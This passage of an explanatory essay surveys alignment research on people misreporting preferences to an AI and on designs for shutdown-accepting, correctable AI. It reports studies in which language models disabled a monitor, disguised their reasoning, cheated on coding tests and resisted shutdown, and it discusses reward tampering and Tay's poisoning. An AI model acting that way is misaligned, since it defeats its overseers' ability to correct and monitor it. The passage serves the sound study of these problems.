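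These models were following instructions to persuade, so the study measures their ability to persuade, not whether an assistant would manipulate people on its own initiative. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections, but less so about an AI that learns from people's answers, because its influence would only need to last until the person answered.

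Designers could limit how much an assistant writes when it asks for a decision. In the experiment, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater under such a limit. A limit would also leave the assistant less room to explain, which is a problem when the person needs facts that only the assistant has.

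## When the people giving guidance have interests of their own

A person can misreport their needs to get more out of an AI, as Alice did when she claimed to need the suite with the terrace. She knew the facts and nobody had influenced her, but her employer was paying. Several people can also compete to steer an AI. Even when everybody tells it the truth, an AI can do harm, because people sometimes want things that hurt others.

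### What the shared objective leaves out

Alice has no reason to mislead an assistant that works only for her. But Rob is supposed to serve her employer. The assistance game has no role for someone who answers questions about an objective she does not share, so an AI built on it treats Alice's claim about the terrace as evidence of what her employer wants.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several *principals*, the people on whose behalf the AI acts. Each principal has a private reward, and the AI tries to maximize a combination of these rewards, such as their sum. The game is no longer fully cooperative, because each principal cares only about their own reward.

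The original game's assumptions still hold when a person sincerely wants something that harms somebody else. If Alice wants to hold a loud party in her hotel room and does not care whether the guests next door can sleep, Rob could learn her true objective exactly, obey every correction and still keep the whole floor awake.

### Two people and a sum

Suppose an AI has to choose between options A and B for two people. Ann values A at 6 and B at 4, while Bob values A at 3 and B at 4. The AI asks for these numbers and picks the option with the higher total.

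| What they report | Total for A | Total for B | The AI's choice | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 9 | 8 | A | 9 |
| Bob reports 10 for B | 9 | 14 | B | 8 |
| Both exaggerate as much as a scale from 0 to 10 allows | 10 | 10 | Coin flip | 8.5 on average |

Bob gains 1 by lying, and Ann loses 2. Any report above 5 for B would have had the same effect. If Ann expects Bob to lie, she will exaggerate too, and the AI will then learn which option each of them prefers but not how strongly.

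People can also gain by lying about things that do not matter to them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, which can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness. One style of reply provides half a unit of each, and another provides three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no friendliness. If both raters are honest, the mixed style has the higher total score, 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike friendliness as much as the second likes it, their weights on friendliness cancel out and the unfriendly style wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains a quarter of a unit, and the second loses half a unit.

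Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider an AI that learns one objective from several people's demonstrations. They show that a person who knows what the others demonstrated can quickly compute the most misleading demonstration to add. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extremely racist messages, which influenced it more than moderate ones would have.

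### Why a correction for noise makes this worse

Suppose the AI asks for repeated choices between A and B instead of numbers, and assumes that both people are noisily rational with β = 1. If both answer honestly, Ann picks A about 88% of the time and Bob picks B about 73%. The AI correctly infers that A is worth 2 more to Ann and B is worth 1 more to Bob, and chooses A. But if Bob instead picks B 99 times out of 100, the AI infers that B is worth 4.6 more to him and chooses B.

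Bob's lie already makes his preference look too strong, and correcting for noise makes the estimate even stronger. If he picks B 90% of the time, the AI infers a difference of 2.2. If its designers then allow for a 5% chance that each answer was reversed by accident, the estimate rises to 2.8.

With numerical reports, the designers could instead pull extreme values towards the middle. But if they move every report halfway towards 5, B still wins, by 12 to 9.5. If they discount only Bob's reports, he can exaggerate more, and if he ever has an urgent need, they will underestimate it.

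They also can't subtract the lie as they could a bias of known size. If they subtract 6 from Bob's reports for B, he can add 12. The error in his reports depends on the rule they use, so they have to choose a rule that gives him less reason to lie.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Consider a rule that takes a ranking of the options from each member of a finite group and picks one option without using chance. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a *dictatorship*, in which one fixed person always gets whichever of the possible winners they rank highest.

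Suppose three raters each rank four replies, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. Two raters rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third rater falsely ranks A last, A drops to 6 points and B, that rater's favorite, wins. This scoring method is called the *Borda count*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how RLHF can implicitly use a version of it when it pools the preferences of raters with different tastes, which can give them a reason to misreport.

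An AI that turns several people's rankings into one choice is also a rule of this kind, however it works internally. Asking for scores or demonstrations instead does not avoid the problem, because a more general theorem of Gibbard's covers any procedure that does not involve chance. If such a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do.

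The theorem shows only that, in some situation, someone can gain by lying. It does not establish how often such situations arise, whether anyone would notice them, or how much damage the lie would do. It also does not apply when only two options can win, since a majority vote is then strategyproof. Bob could manipulate the choice between A and B because the AI added up the strengths of people's preferences. A majority vote would prevent this, but it would not account for Ann caring twice as much as he does about which option wins.

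Kleine Buening and colleagues study k raters whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. They show that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce the value of an existing method's result from near its maximum to near zero by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A strategyproof method removes the incentive to misreport, but without further assumptions, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

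### Paying for the harm to others

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. In the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for whatever loss their participation causes the others. If Bob is honest, A wins with or without him, so he pays nothing. If he reports 10 for B, B wins and Ann gets 4 instead of 6, so he pays 2 for a gain of 1. When both are honest, Ann pays 1, because without her B would win and Bob would get 1 more. She is left with 5, more than the 4 she would get from B.

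Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted VCG-style payments to groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a language model. The training maximizes the sum of the groups' reported values minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Suppose a group values some replies more than others but gives none a value of zero. Without payments, it can gain by understating the value of its least favourite reply, whatever the other groups report. With the payments, each group does best by reporting its values honestly. If errors in processing the reports are small, a group can gain only a little by lying.

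The researchers tested the payments on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with one group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences with the other group got a model it liked better, but the payments cancelled out the benefit.

Calculating the exact payments takes an extra training run for each group. The provider can stop these runs early, but it may then have to pay some groups. It can also reuse versions saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee. A more basic problem is that the payments use money to measure how much people care. If Bob is poor, he may care more than Ann and still be unable to outbid her.

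### Limiting what people can want

The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking. Suppose instead that three people are choosing how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each prefers settings closer to their own ideal. If their ideals are 2, 5 and 9, the AI can choose the median, 5. The person who wants 9 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median would still be 5. If the AI used the average, this lie would raise the setting from 5.3 to 5.7.

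Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the behaviour with the best worst-case value. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that person labels, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The result approaches the best possible total as raters and comparisons per rater both increase, provided that comparisons per rater increase much faster. If the number of raters doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound on the loss from estimation errors.

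These guarantees require raters who represent the population and an AI that can adjust every feature independently. An AI choosing among hotels could not do this, because a city may have no hotel that is quiet, central and cheap. The median must also approach the average as the number of raters grows, which does not happen when opinions are lopsided. If nine people in ten do not care about allergy warnings and the tenth gives them a weight of 50, the average weight is 5 but the median is zero.

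### Leaving it to chance

Under a *random dictatorship*, the AI picks Ann or Bob at random and follows that person's wishes. Neither gains by lying, because a report matters only if the person who made it is picked. The expected total is 8.5 instead of 9. With k people, if no outcome has negative value for anyone, the expected total is at least 1/k of the best possible total. No strategyproof method can guarantee more in Kleine Buening and colleagues' general case.

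The loss can be much larger when some outcomes are harmful. Suppose an option is worth 1 to each of 99 people and −1,000 to one other, and rejecting it is worth 0 to everyone. A random dictatorship adopts it 99% of the time, for an expected total of about −892. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that the worst-case loss has no limit, for the same reason. They also studied real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The loss was limited in all four datasets because none had a small group with very strong preferences opposing a large majority with weak ones.

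They assume, like Kleine Buening and colleagues, that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. Under this assumption, random dictatorship is only one of many strategyproof rules. The AI can also hold a separate vote on each question it will face, counting which answer people prefer but not how strongly. A single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected result, or one as close to it as the designers like, so the AI does not need a separate model for each person.

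Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters always pick the reply they prefer and the model faces the same questions in use as in training. Their result differs from Kleine Buening and colleagues' because the two papers make different assumptions about how the model uses its scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model gives higher-scoring replies more often, so one rater's vote shifts the odds only a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the AI picks whatever has the highest total, so a small exaggeration can reverse the decision. Developers usually train models towards high scores, which is closer to the second case.

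### Watching what people do for themselves

People can gain by misleading an AI that learns from their actions. Doing so has a drawback that lying in a survey doesn't, because they have to live with what they do. Suppose Bob and two colleagues each choose a method for doing a job while an AI watches. The AI then adopts the most common method and breaks ties at random. Bob values a day of methods A, B and C at 5, 4 and 0. One colleague uses B and the other uses C. If Bob uses A, the three-way tie gives him 3 a day on average once the AI takes over. If he uses B instead, he loses 1 a day while the AI watches, but B wins and he gets 4 a day afterwards.

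By pretending, Bob gains 1 for each day the AI works but loses 1 for each day it watches. If the AI will work for thirty days, it has to watch for more than thirty before honesty is clearly better for him. If A and B were closer in value, it would have to watch longer.

Fickinger and colleagues call a process *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. They prove that people then do best by being honest, under any rule for combining the demonstrations. Their printed bound guarantees this only for tasks with a single step, because a lie can gain more over several steps. Even a smaller share of reward from their own actions gives people less reason to lie. In a vote among three people on three options, a voter could gain by misreporting in a third of all possible combinations of values. If voters also have to live with the option they vote for, and this matters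 to them as much as the result, that fraction falls to a ninth.

Even when people act honestly, their actions reveal too little about how much they care. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people benefit from each action only once, so that they work down their lists from best to worst. The AI then learns their full rankings, but the best possible total can still be larger than the total it achieves by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

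They add that Tay would not have learned to make racist remarks if it had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But developers cannot easily create similar consequences for paid raters, who seldom have to use the chatbot they are training.

### What paid annotators gain from their answers

Most paid annotators probably care more about earning money without too much effort than about steering the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) model a company that cannot see how carefully its annotators work. The company can have experts check some answers, repeat questions to check for consistency, or include *golden questions* with known answers, and then tie pay to the results.

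Suppose that comparing two replies carefully takes ten cents' worth more effort than guessing, and that one question in ten is golden. Someone who guesses will get half of the golden questions wrong, so a penalty of p for each wrong answer costs them 0.05p per question on average. If careful annotators always pass, the penalty has to be more than $2 to make careful work worthwhile. But the same penalty gives annotators who honestly disagree with the official answer a reason to give it anyway. Consistency checks avoid this problem, but they would not catch someone who always picks the longer reply.

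These papers calculate what a rational annotator would do, but there is less evidence of what real annotators do. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, falsely claimed in screening questions to have the required background, experience or devices so they could get better-paid tasks. These lies make it harder to know whose preferences a company has collected, though they don't show that workers would lie about which of two replies is better. Paying evaluators more for correct judgements doesn't fix every mistake either. Wen and colleagues did this in their experiment, and RLHF still made the evaluators approve more wrong answers.

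If raters' judgments can later be checked against the truth, the system can give more influence to the accurate ones. In Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters give the probability that one reply will turn out better than another, and the system reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error. A rater who believes the chance is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so they can expect to keep more influence by being honest. Over time, the system's average error approaches that of the best rater.

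The method assumes that raters want as much weight as possible and do not care what the model does. A rater with a political aim might give up some weight to push the model in one direction. The method also needs a correct answer to check against. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan apply it to reports of traffic jams, which road sensors can confirm afterwards, but no sensor can confirm whether a blunt reply is better than a gentle one.

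### People whom nobody asks

None of these methods protects people outside the group that the AI serves. Suppose Ann and Bob both report honestly, but option A makes their neighbour Carl worse off by 5. The AI still chooses A, because its total for Ann and Bob is 9 and B's is 8. With Carl included, A's total is 4 and B's is still 8. The AI has learned the correct objective for its principals and would accept any correction from them, but the three people are worse off overall than if Bob had lied and the AI had chosen B.

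Designers could include Carl in the sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to guarantee each person a minimum result by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Under ordinary RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the rule that maximized the total, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The guarantee prevented this but lowered the average result. But the guarantee covers only people whose preferences the designers have collected, and designers cannot ask people who have never heard of the system or are not yet born. The paper does not prove that this scheme is strategyproof, so people might gain by inventing harms.

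Adding everyone's wishes together does not prevent cruelty. If ten people each gain 1 from watching Carl lose 5, hurting him raises the total by 5. Designers who want to prevent this have to decide that some wishes do not count, or set limits that no total can override. They would still have to do so if the AI learned people's wishes more accurately.

### One accountable person or many

Giving one person control avoids the contest between Ann and Bob. It is clear whose instructions the AI should follow, and that person has no reason to mislead it about what they want. If something goes wrong, a court or an employer knows whom to hold responsible. Holding that person responsible can also protect outsiders. If Ann were in charge and had to compensate Carl for his loss, A would be worth only 1 to her and B 4, so she would choose B. But this only works if Carl knows he was harmed, can prove who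 did it and is able to complain.

This person is a dictator in the theorem's sense, and perhaps in the ordinary sense too, which is dangerous because nobody else can stop the AI if that person is cruel or badly mistaken. Letting many people guide the AI gives those it affects a chance to object, and they may know things that a single principal does not.

Sharing the off switch has its own drawbacks. Suppose any one of ten people can stop a plan, and their mistakes are independent. Even if each person catches only half of all bad plans, fewer than one in a thousand gets past all ten. But if each also wrongly stops one good plan in fifty, the group stops about 18% of good plans. An AI as confident as Neth's Rob would no longer defer to the group. Anyone with a veto could also threaten to use it unless they got something for themselves.

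Even a large group of raters may not represent the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if a company pools labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences, which does not make it reflect society's preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that accounts for each group's share of the population and uses it to limit how much the group can gain by manipulation. Somebody still has to decide which groups to count. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and minimum guarantees has a great deal of power, and leave open who that should be.

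In one compromise, many people would agree on limits that protect outsiders, and one accountable person would direct the AI within them. Bob could still try to influence the limits, but he would find it harder to work out which lie would help him, because he wouldn't yet know which decisions the limits would affect.

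## Designs meant to stay safe despite human error

Carey's hard-coded shutdown works because it does not depend on what the AI believes. Newer designs try to protect more of an AI's behaviour against mistakes, and the following example shows how they differ. Alice's laptop is full, so she orders Rob to permanently erase twenty years of family photos from it. She is certain that she has a backup, but it stopped working in the spring. Freeing up the space would be worth 5 to her if she were right, but without a working backup the order is worth −1,000.

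### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi replaces the AI's single objective with five separate utilities. In the one-step version, where the AI has the same three choices as in the off-switch game, they are:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch will work.
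3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the AI says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well anyone could pursue a range of other goals afterwards.
5. **Task:** the ordinary value of the result, which must lie between −B and B.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. Three conditions keep the gaps between them wide enough:

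- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the smallest caution penalty above zero

Suppose B is 10 and c is 0.5. The weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet all three conditions. Whatever else happens, an AI that waits scores at least 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20, and an AI that acts at once scores at most −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, so the AI always waits.

This comparison doesn't depend on Alice's accuracy, so the AI waits for her even if she decides by flipping a coin. In the original off-switch game, a confident AI stops deferring when her error rate passes a limit. The AI here also waits regardless of what it and Alice each know, which avoids the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found, where informing the human makes the AI ask less. As long as the AI has the utilities its designers intended, it accepts correction under every kind of human error.

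That does not guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that the two are logically independent, using an example in which the overseer approves everything, acting is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1. The AI waits, tells the truth, gets permission and then acts, which does more harm than stopping. To prove a benefit, he has to assume that stopping does no harm on average and that the human is *vigilant*, meaning she stops any action that, given what she knows, is worth less on average than stopping.

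Alice is more confident in her backup than she should be, so she is not vigilant. But even a vigilant Alice might lose her photos. If only one backup in a thousand fails, erasing the photos is worth about 4 on average, so she would still approve. The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so it allows one Alice in a thousand to lose all her photos.

In the test case, Rob proposes the deletion, Alice approves, and Rob erases the photos. Rob cannot decline, because the first utility scores Rob switching itself off as badly as acting without permission. The truthfulness utility helps only if the task utility is right. Among the true messages that satisfy the caution utility, Rob picks the one with the best expected result for the task. When Rob knows that the backup failed, it tells Alice if its task utility counts the photos, but keeps quiet if that utility counts only free disk space,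 since an empty message contains no lie.

The caution utility gives less protection than its name suggests. It averages over the goals that designers list. If they list twenty, and only one involves looking at old photos, the penalty for erasing the photos is at most 0.05. For that penalty to outweigh the task, the designers would need a caution weight above 400 instead of 40. If no goal on the list involves the photos, there may be no penalty for erasing them. And Nayebi aims to prevent only irreversible actions that the human has not approved.

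### How accurate the utilities have to be

Real systems would have to learn these utilities, so Nayebi allows for two errors. The model error, ε_model, is the largest gap between the learned and the intended total utility in any possible history. The control error, ε_ctrl, is how far the AI's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The probability that the AI acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

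C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C becomes smaller as the weights exceed their required minimums by more. With the weights above, C is about 3. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten lowers it to 0.013.

This way of gaining safety is harder than it looks, because an error in a utility counts in proportion to its weight. Suppose the learned versions of the four safety utilities are all wrong by the same small amount and everything else is perfect. For the bound to keep failures below 1%, that amount could be no more than about 0.0001, on utilities that range over one or two units. The bound is a worst case, and a real system might do much better. But developers normally measure a model's average error, while the theorem requires a limit on its largest error. If the AI misjudged what counts as waiting in a single rare situation, its error could exceed that limit.

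Over many rounds, the guarantee weakens further, because the gaps between weights must also outweigh everything the AI could gain later by failing to wait now. Unless the rewards are limited in some other way, this is possible only if the AI gives very little weight to the future. Nayebi says the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before, can be at most one third. His conditions imply that it must be less than one ninth, because the gap for the caution utility is smaller than α₄, while the term for the future contains all four safety weights, none of them below α₄. For an AI that gives the future more weight, he suggests clipping (capping) the rewards.

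The proof of benefit over many rounds applies to almost no cases. It requires the expected task value at every step to be at least B, the most the task can ever be worth, and even then it permits no error. The requirements are this strict because the proof allows for stopping to be worth as much as B. If stopping were always worth 0, the proof would require only a vigilant human when the AI made no errors.

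Nayebi suggests ways to build each utility from signals in current language models, such as the probability of a stop token for deference, but reports no experiments. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can always determine whether an AI that somebody has tampered with will ever break these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Turning a goal into one that accepts updates

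Another design works with almost any goal, good or bad. Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* constructs a version of the goal that accepts updates sent through channels the designers choose. A shutdown counts as an update. The construction has four parts:

1. The AI gets the option of refusing updates for free, so every action comes in two versions, one that refuses them and one that accepts them.
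2. For each action, the AI predicts how much reward it would earn under the original goal if it refused. This prediction becomes its reward for choosing the action, whether it refuses or accepts.
3. The AI gets a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts.
4. The AI cares only about the reward for its present choice.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes four steps, but halfway along it the robot has a 50% chance of being asked to shut down. A detour takes six steps and passes a button that blocks such requests.

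| Plan | Reward under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Detour to the button, refusing shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Detour to the button, accepting shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

Letting the AI refuse helps make it accept, because an AI that can refuse without penalty has no reason to waste two steps on the button. The prediction in the second part therefore favours the direct route, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing.

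Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not itself place value on which goal the AI has. Until the first request for an update, the AI performs as well as it would have with the original goal, provided that the effects of its actions don't depend on which goal it is pursuing. The AI also lets people interrupt it mid-action. It gains nothing by tampering with how it is scored, because it receives its reward when it chooses an action, before it acts. An extension covers other AIs that it might create, but requires a list of the actions that would create an AI without this property.

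The transformation removes the AI's reason to block updates, but the AI may still have other reasons to take actions that happen to block them. If the detour were worth 0.01 more than the direct route for some unrelated reason, the robot would press the button. Carey's test of utility indifference failed in the same way. Hudson notes that an AI could prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel always carries at least a small penalty.

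He also tested the idea on three language models. They had to write code that passed a series of tests, which they could do only by cheating. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. Cheating did not decrease, and the models still did it about 92% of the time. Because the experiment changed only the instructions, it does not show what training on such a goal would do.

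In the photo example, if Alice's order arrives through the channel as a new goal, Rob accepts the goal and erases the photos. If Rob's original goal already favoured free disk space, it might erase them before she thought of sending an update. Hudson warns that an AI can do serious damage before a correction arrives, and that whoever controls the channel could redirect the AI towards private interests.

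### Reading more into a person's choices

Other researchers keep the assistance game and improve how the AI interprets people. The block-building robot described by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fails because it reads each of the person's moves as if she were building alone. Her shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top. Their remedy has the robot reason as follows:

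1. A person who wants the other shape and thinks only about building could start with either block.
2. A simple robot that saw a block on top would be sure she wanted the other shape. A block at the side would leave it slightly less sure.
3. A person who wants the other shape and foresees this will therefore start on top.
4. A block at the side must then mean that she wants the shape with two side blocks.

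If the person is perfectly rational, the robot learns her goal from one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is the best possible strategy for both players in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. Finding this strategy takes little computation, whereas solving assistance games exactly is usually intractable.

The method is sensitive to noise when the robot starts with a badly wrong belief. Suppose a correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and the simple robot in step 2 is noisily rational with β = 1. If the robot initially gives her shape a 20% probability, a side block corrects its belief as long as her β is below about 0.37. If it starts at 1%, her β has to be below about 0.004. In that case, a person who wanted the other shape would gain only 0.017 by starting on top, so only a person who almost never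 made mistakes would reliably do so.

The person also has to know the convention. Suppose nine people in ten want the other shape, the robot knows this, and nobody thinks about how the robot will interpret their actions. The old robot always builds the other shape and is right 90% of the time. The new one misreads everyone who wants that shape but happens to start at the side. If half of them start there, it is right only 55% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot responds better to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true in the sense that anyone who learns the convention can get either shape, but people who have not learned it will not necessarily be better off.

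An AI can also mistake a hard choice for a careless one. Suppose one hotel is close to Alice's conference and another is close to her sister, and she does not know which matters more. If her AI, Rob, makes her choose, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position will look irrational to an AI that assumes she has a single utility. If Rob concludes that she answers at random, it no longer has a reason to defer to her.

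Their remedy is to let her say that she cannot choose, and to have the AI learn several utilities at once. If the AI has learned that she cannot compare two options, it has no reason to count her wavering between them as error. In a small demonstration, a model recovered two hidden utilities from 100 simulated choices among 60 options, up to differences that do not affect any choice. The remedy keeps the AI from underestimating people's reliability, but it does not address real mistakes like Alice's, since she had no trouble deciding about her photos.

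For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues go further than Nayebi, whose finite weights work only if designers have set B correctly. With the weights at 73 to 1, the guarantee would lapse if the task could be worth 100 instead of 10. Benavoli and colleagues instead give obedience to a shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because one level is infinitely more important than the next. Whether shutdown is good then depends on what the person says, so the AI has no general preference for staying on or being off.

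An AI that took infinite priority literally would abandon its whole task to reduce its chance of missing a shutdown instruction by one in a billion. It is also unclear how to build such a ranking into a language model. Developers usually intend the system prompt, the instructions they write before a conversation begins, to take precedence over the user's messages. But Benavoli and colleagues describe shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

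### A rough idea of what people want

Paul Christiano thinks designers can do without most of this precision. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he proposes an AI that acts on what its overseer wants now, including what she wants from the AI itself. When she presses the button, it switches off because she wants it to. It does not have to infer anything about her deeper values from the press, and designers do not have to balance its incentives.

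An AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want the off switch to work and do not want to be deceived. Rob might be wrong about which hotels Alice likes, and about nearly all her other preferences, and still get this right. Christiano adds that such an AI would help people correct its remaining errors, since even with a poor model of Alice it could predict that she would like it to have a better one. He therefore expects a wide range of imperfect starting points to lead to acceptable results. He considers an AI that pursues its own estimate of her long-term values more fragile, because a slight error in that estimate can make the AI and Alice adversaries.

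This prediction does seem easy to make, but it is less clear that an AI will act on it. The language models that bypassed a shutdown instruction or disabled a monitor could probably have said what their operators wanted if asked. Christiano's proposal depends on training an AI that acts on such predictions. He acknowledges in *Corrigibility* that his argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that corrigibility learned from examples cannot protect people if the learning fails in a new situation. He considers adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a system fail, the most plausible remedy.

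His approach handles one version of the test case well. If Rob knows that the backup failed, it can easily predict that Alice would want to hear about it before losing her photos. It tells her, and she changes her mind. If she doesn't believe Rob and insists, she wants the photos erased and also wants an AI that obeys her, so both wishes favor erasing them. If Rob doesn't know that the backup failed either, it can't warn her.

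### Checking feedback against other sources

When neither the person nor the AI can tell that an answer is wrong, they need another source of information. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the reward an AI observes, which can be wrong in some situations. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

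Unless the errors are limited, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that certain situations, such as being in the laboratory, always give correct readings, and that at most q of the other situations give false ones.

Cross-checking is useful once the AI can learn about a situation without being in it. If at most q sources are wrong, the majority of reports from any 2q + 1 sources will be correct. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the safest of the methods they compare are learning values from stories and semi-supervised learning, in which the AI receives feedback on only part of its behaviour. Assistance games are more vulnerable to error because an AI that misinterprets what its supervisor does in one situation may conclude that she wants to stay in it.

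Another design is an AI that picks at random among options that look good enough. Suppose 200 options are worth at least 0.8 and another ten look perfect but are worthless. An AI that picks the option that looks best always gets a worthless one, while an AI that picks at random from all 210 gets one less than 5% of the time. This limits the damage over many small decisions, but a 5% risk is far too high when a single wrong choice is irreversible.

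A later method deals with an AI that influences the feedback it receives. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from her answer. For example, suppose the AI is equally likely to choose working honestly, which she would rate at 5, and tampering with the ratings, which she would rate at 0. Whenever it carries out the tampering, the rating reads 10, whichever action she was asked about.

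| Action | Average rating if the AI asks about what it did | Average rating if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Working honestly | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| Tampering | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

When the AI asks about a separate action, each rating has the same 50% chance of being replaced by a 10. Tampering then favours neither action, and honest work scores higher because the supervisor's real rating of it is higher. The result can change if the interference affects the two ratings differently. For example, if tampering made the rating 10 for tampering and 0 for honest work, tampering would score 5 and honest work 2.5. Talking a supervisor into liking a bad plan would be this kind of interference. The method also doesn't correct mistaken views the supervisor held before the AI did anything.

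### Obeying or refusing

None of these designs reliably saves Alice's photos, and most of them would have Rob follow the order. The alternative is to let Rob refuse. Suppose one in a hundred such orders is mistaken and is worth −1,000 to her, while the others are worth 5 each. If Rob always obeys, an order is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5 on average. If he instead refuses nine in ten of the mistaken orders and 5% of the sound ones, the average rises to about 3.7.

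But the mistake may be Rob's. Suppose its designers taught it to value free disk space, and it starts to erase the photos on its own initiative. Alice tells it to stop. A Rob that can overrule any order it considers mistaken will carry on. If Alice lost 1,000 this way just once in every 114 orders, the losses would cancel the entire gain from letting Rob refuse. Milli and colleagues' test, in which an AI obeys for a trial period before it may use its own judgement, would not reliably detect such a Rob.

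Designers can reduce this risk by letting Rob refuse orders to do something, but never orders to stop. Rob would still save the photos if it were working correctly. A faulty Rob could be unhelpful, but Alice could stop anything it started if she noticed in time.

A design that falls back on inaction works only where doing nothing is safe. A car that stops on a motorway because its passenger panics may kill her, and an AI that declines to close a leaking gas valve does harm. In such cases, either obeying or refusing can be an irreversible mistake, so designers have to decide in advance whose judgement counts.

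### Time, undo and second opinions

A delay gives people time to find a mistake without giving Rob any more authority. Suppose Rob waits a week before it erases anything permanently, which reduces the value to Alice by 0.5 per order, and four in five of her mistakes are found in that time. A fully obedient Rob would then be worth about 2.5 per order instead of −5. Moving the photos to a folder that empties itself after a week has the same effect, with an even smaller loss if she does not need all the space at once.

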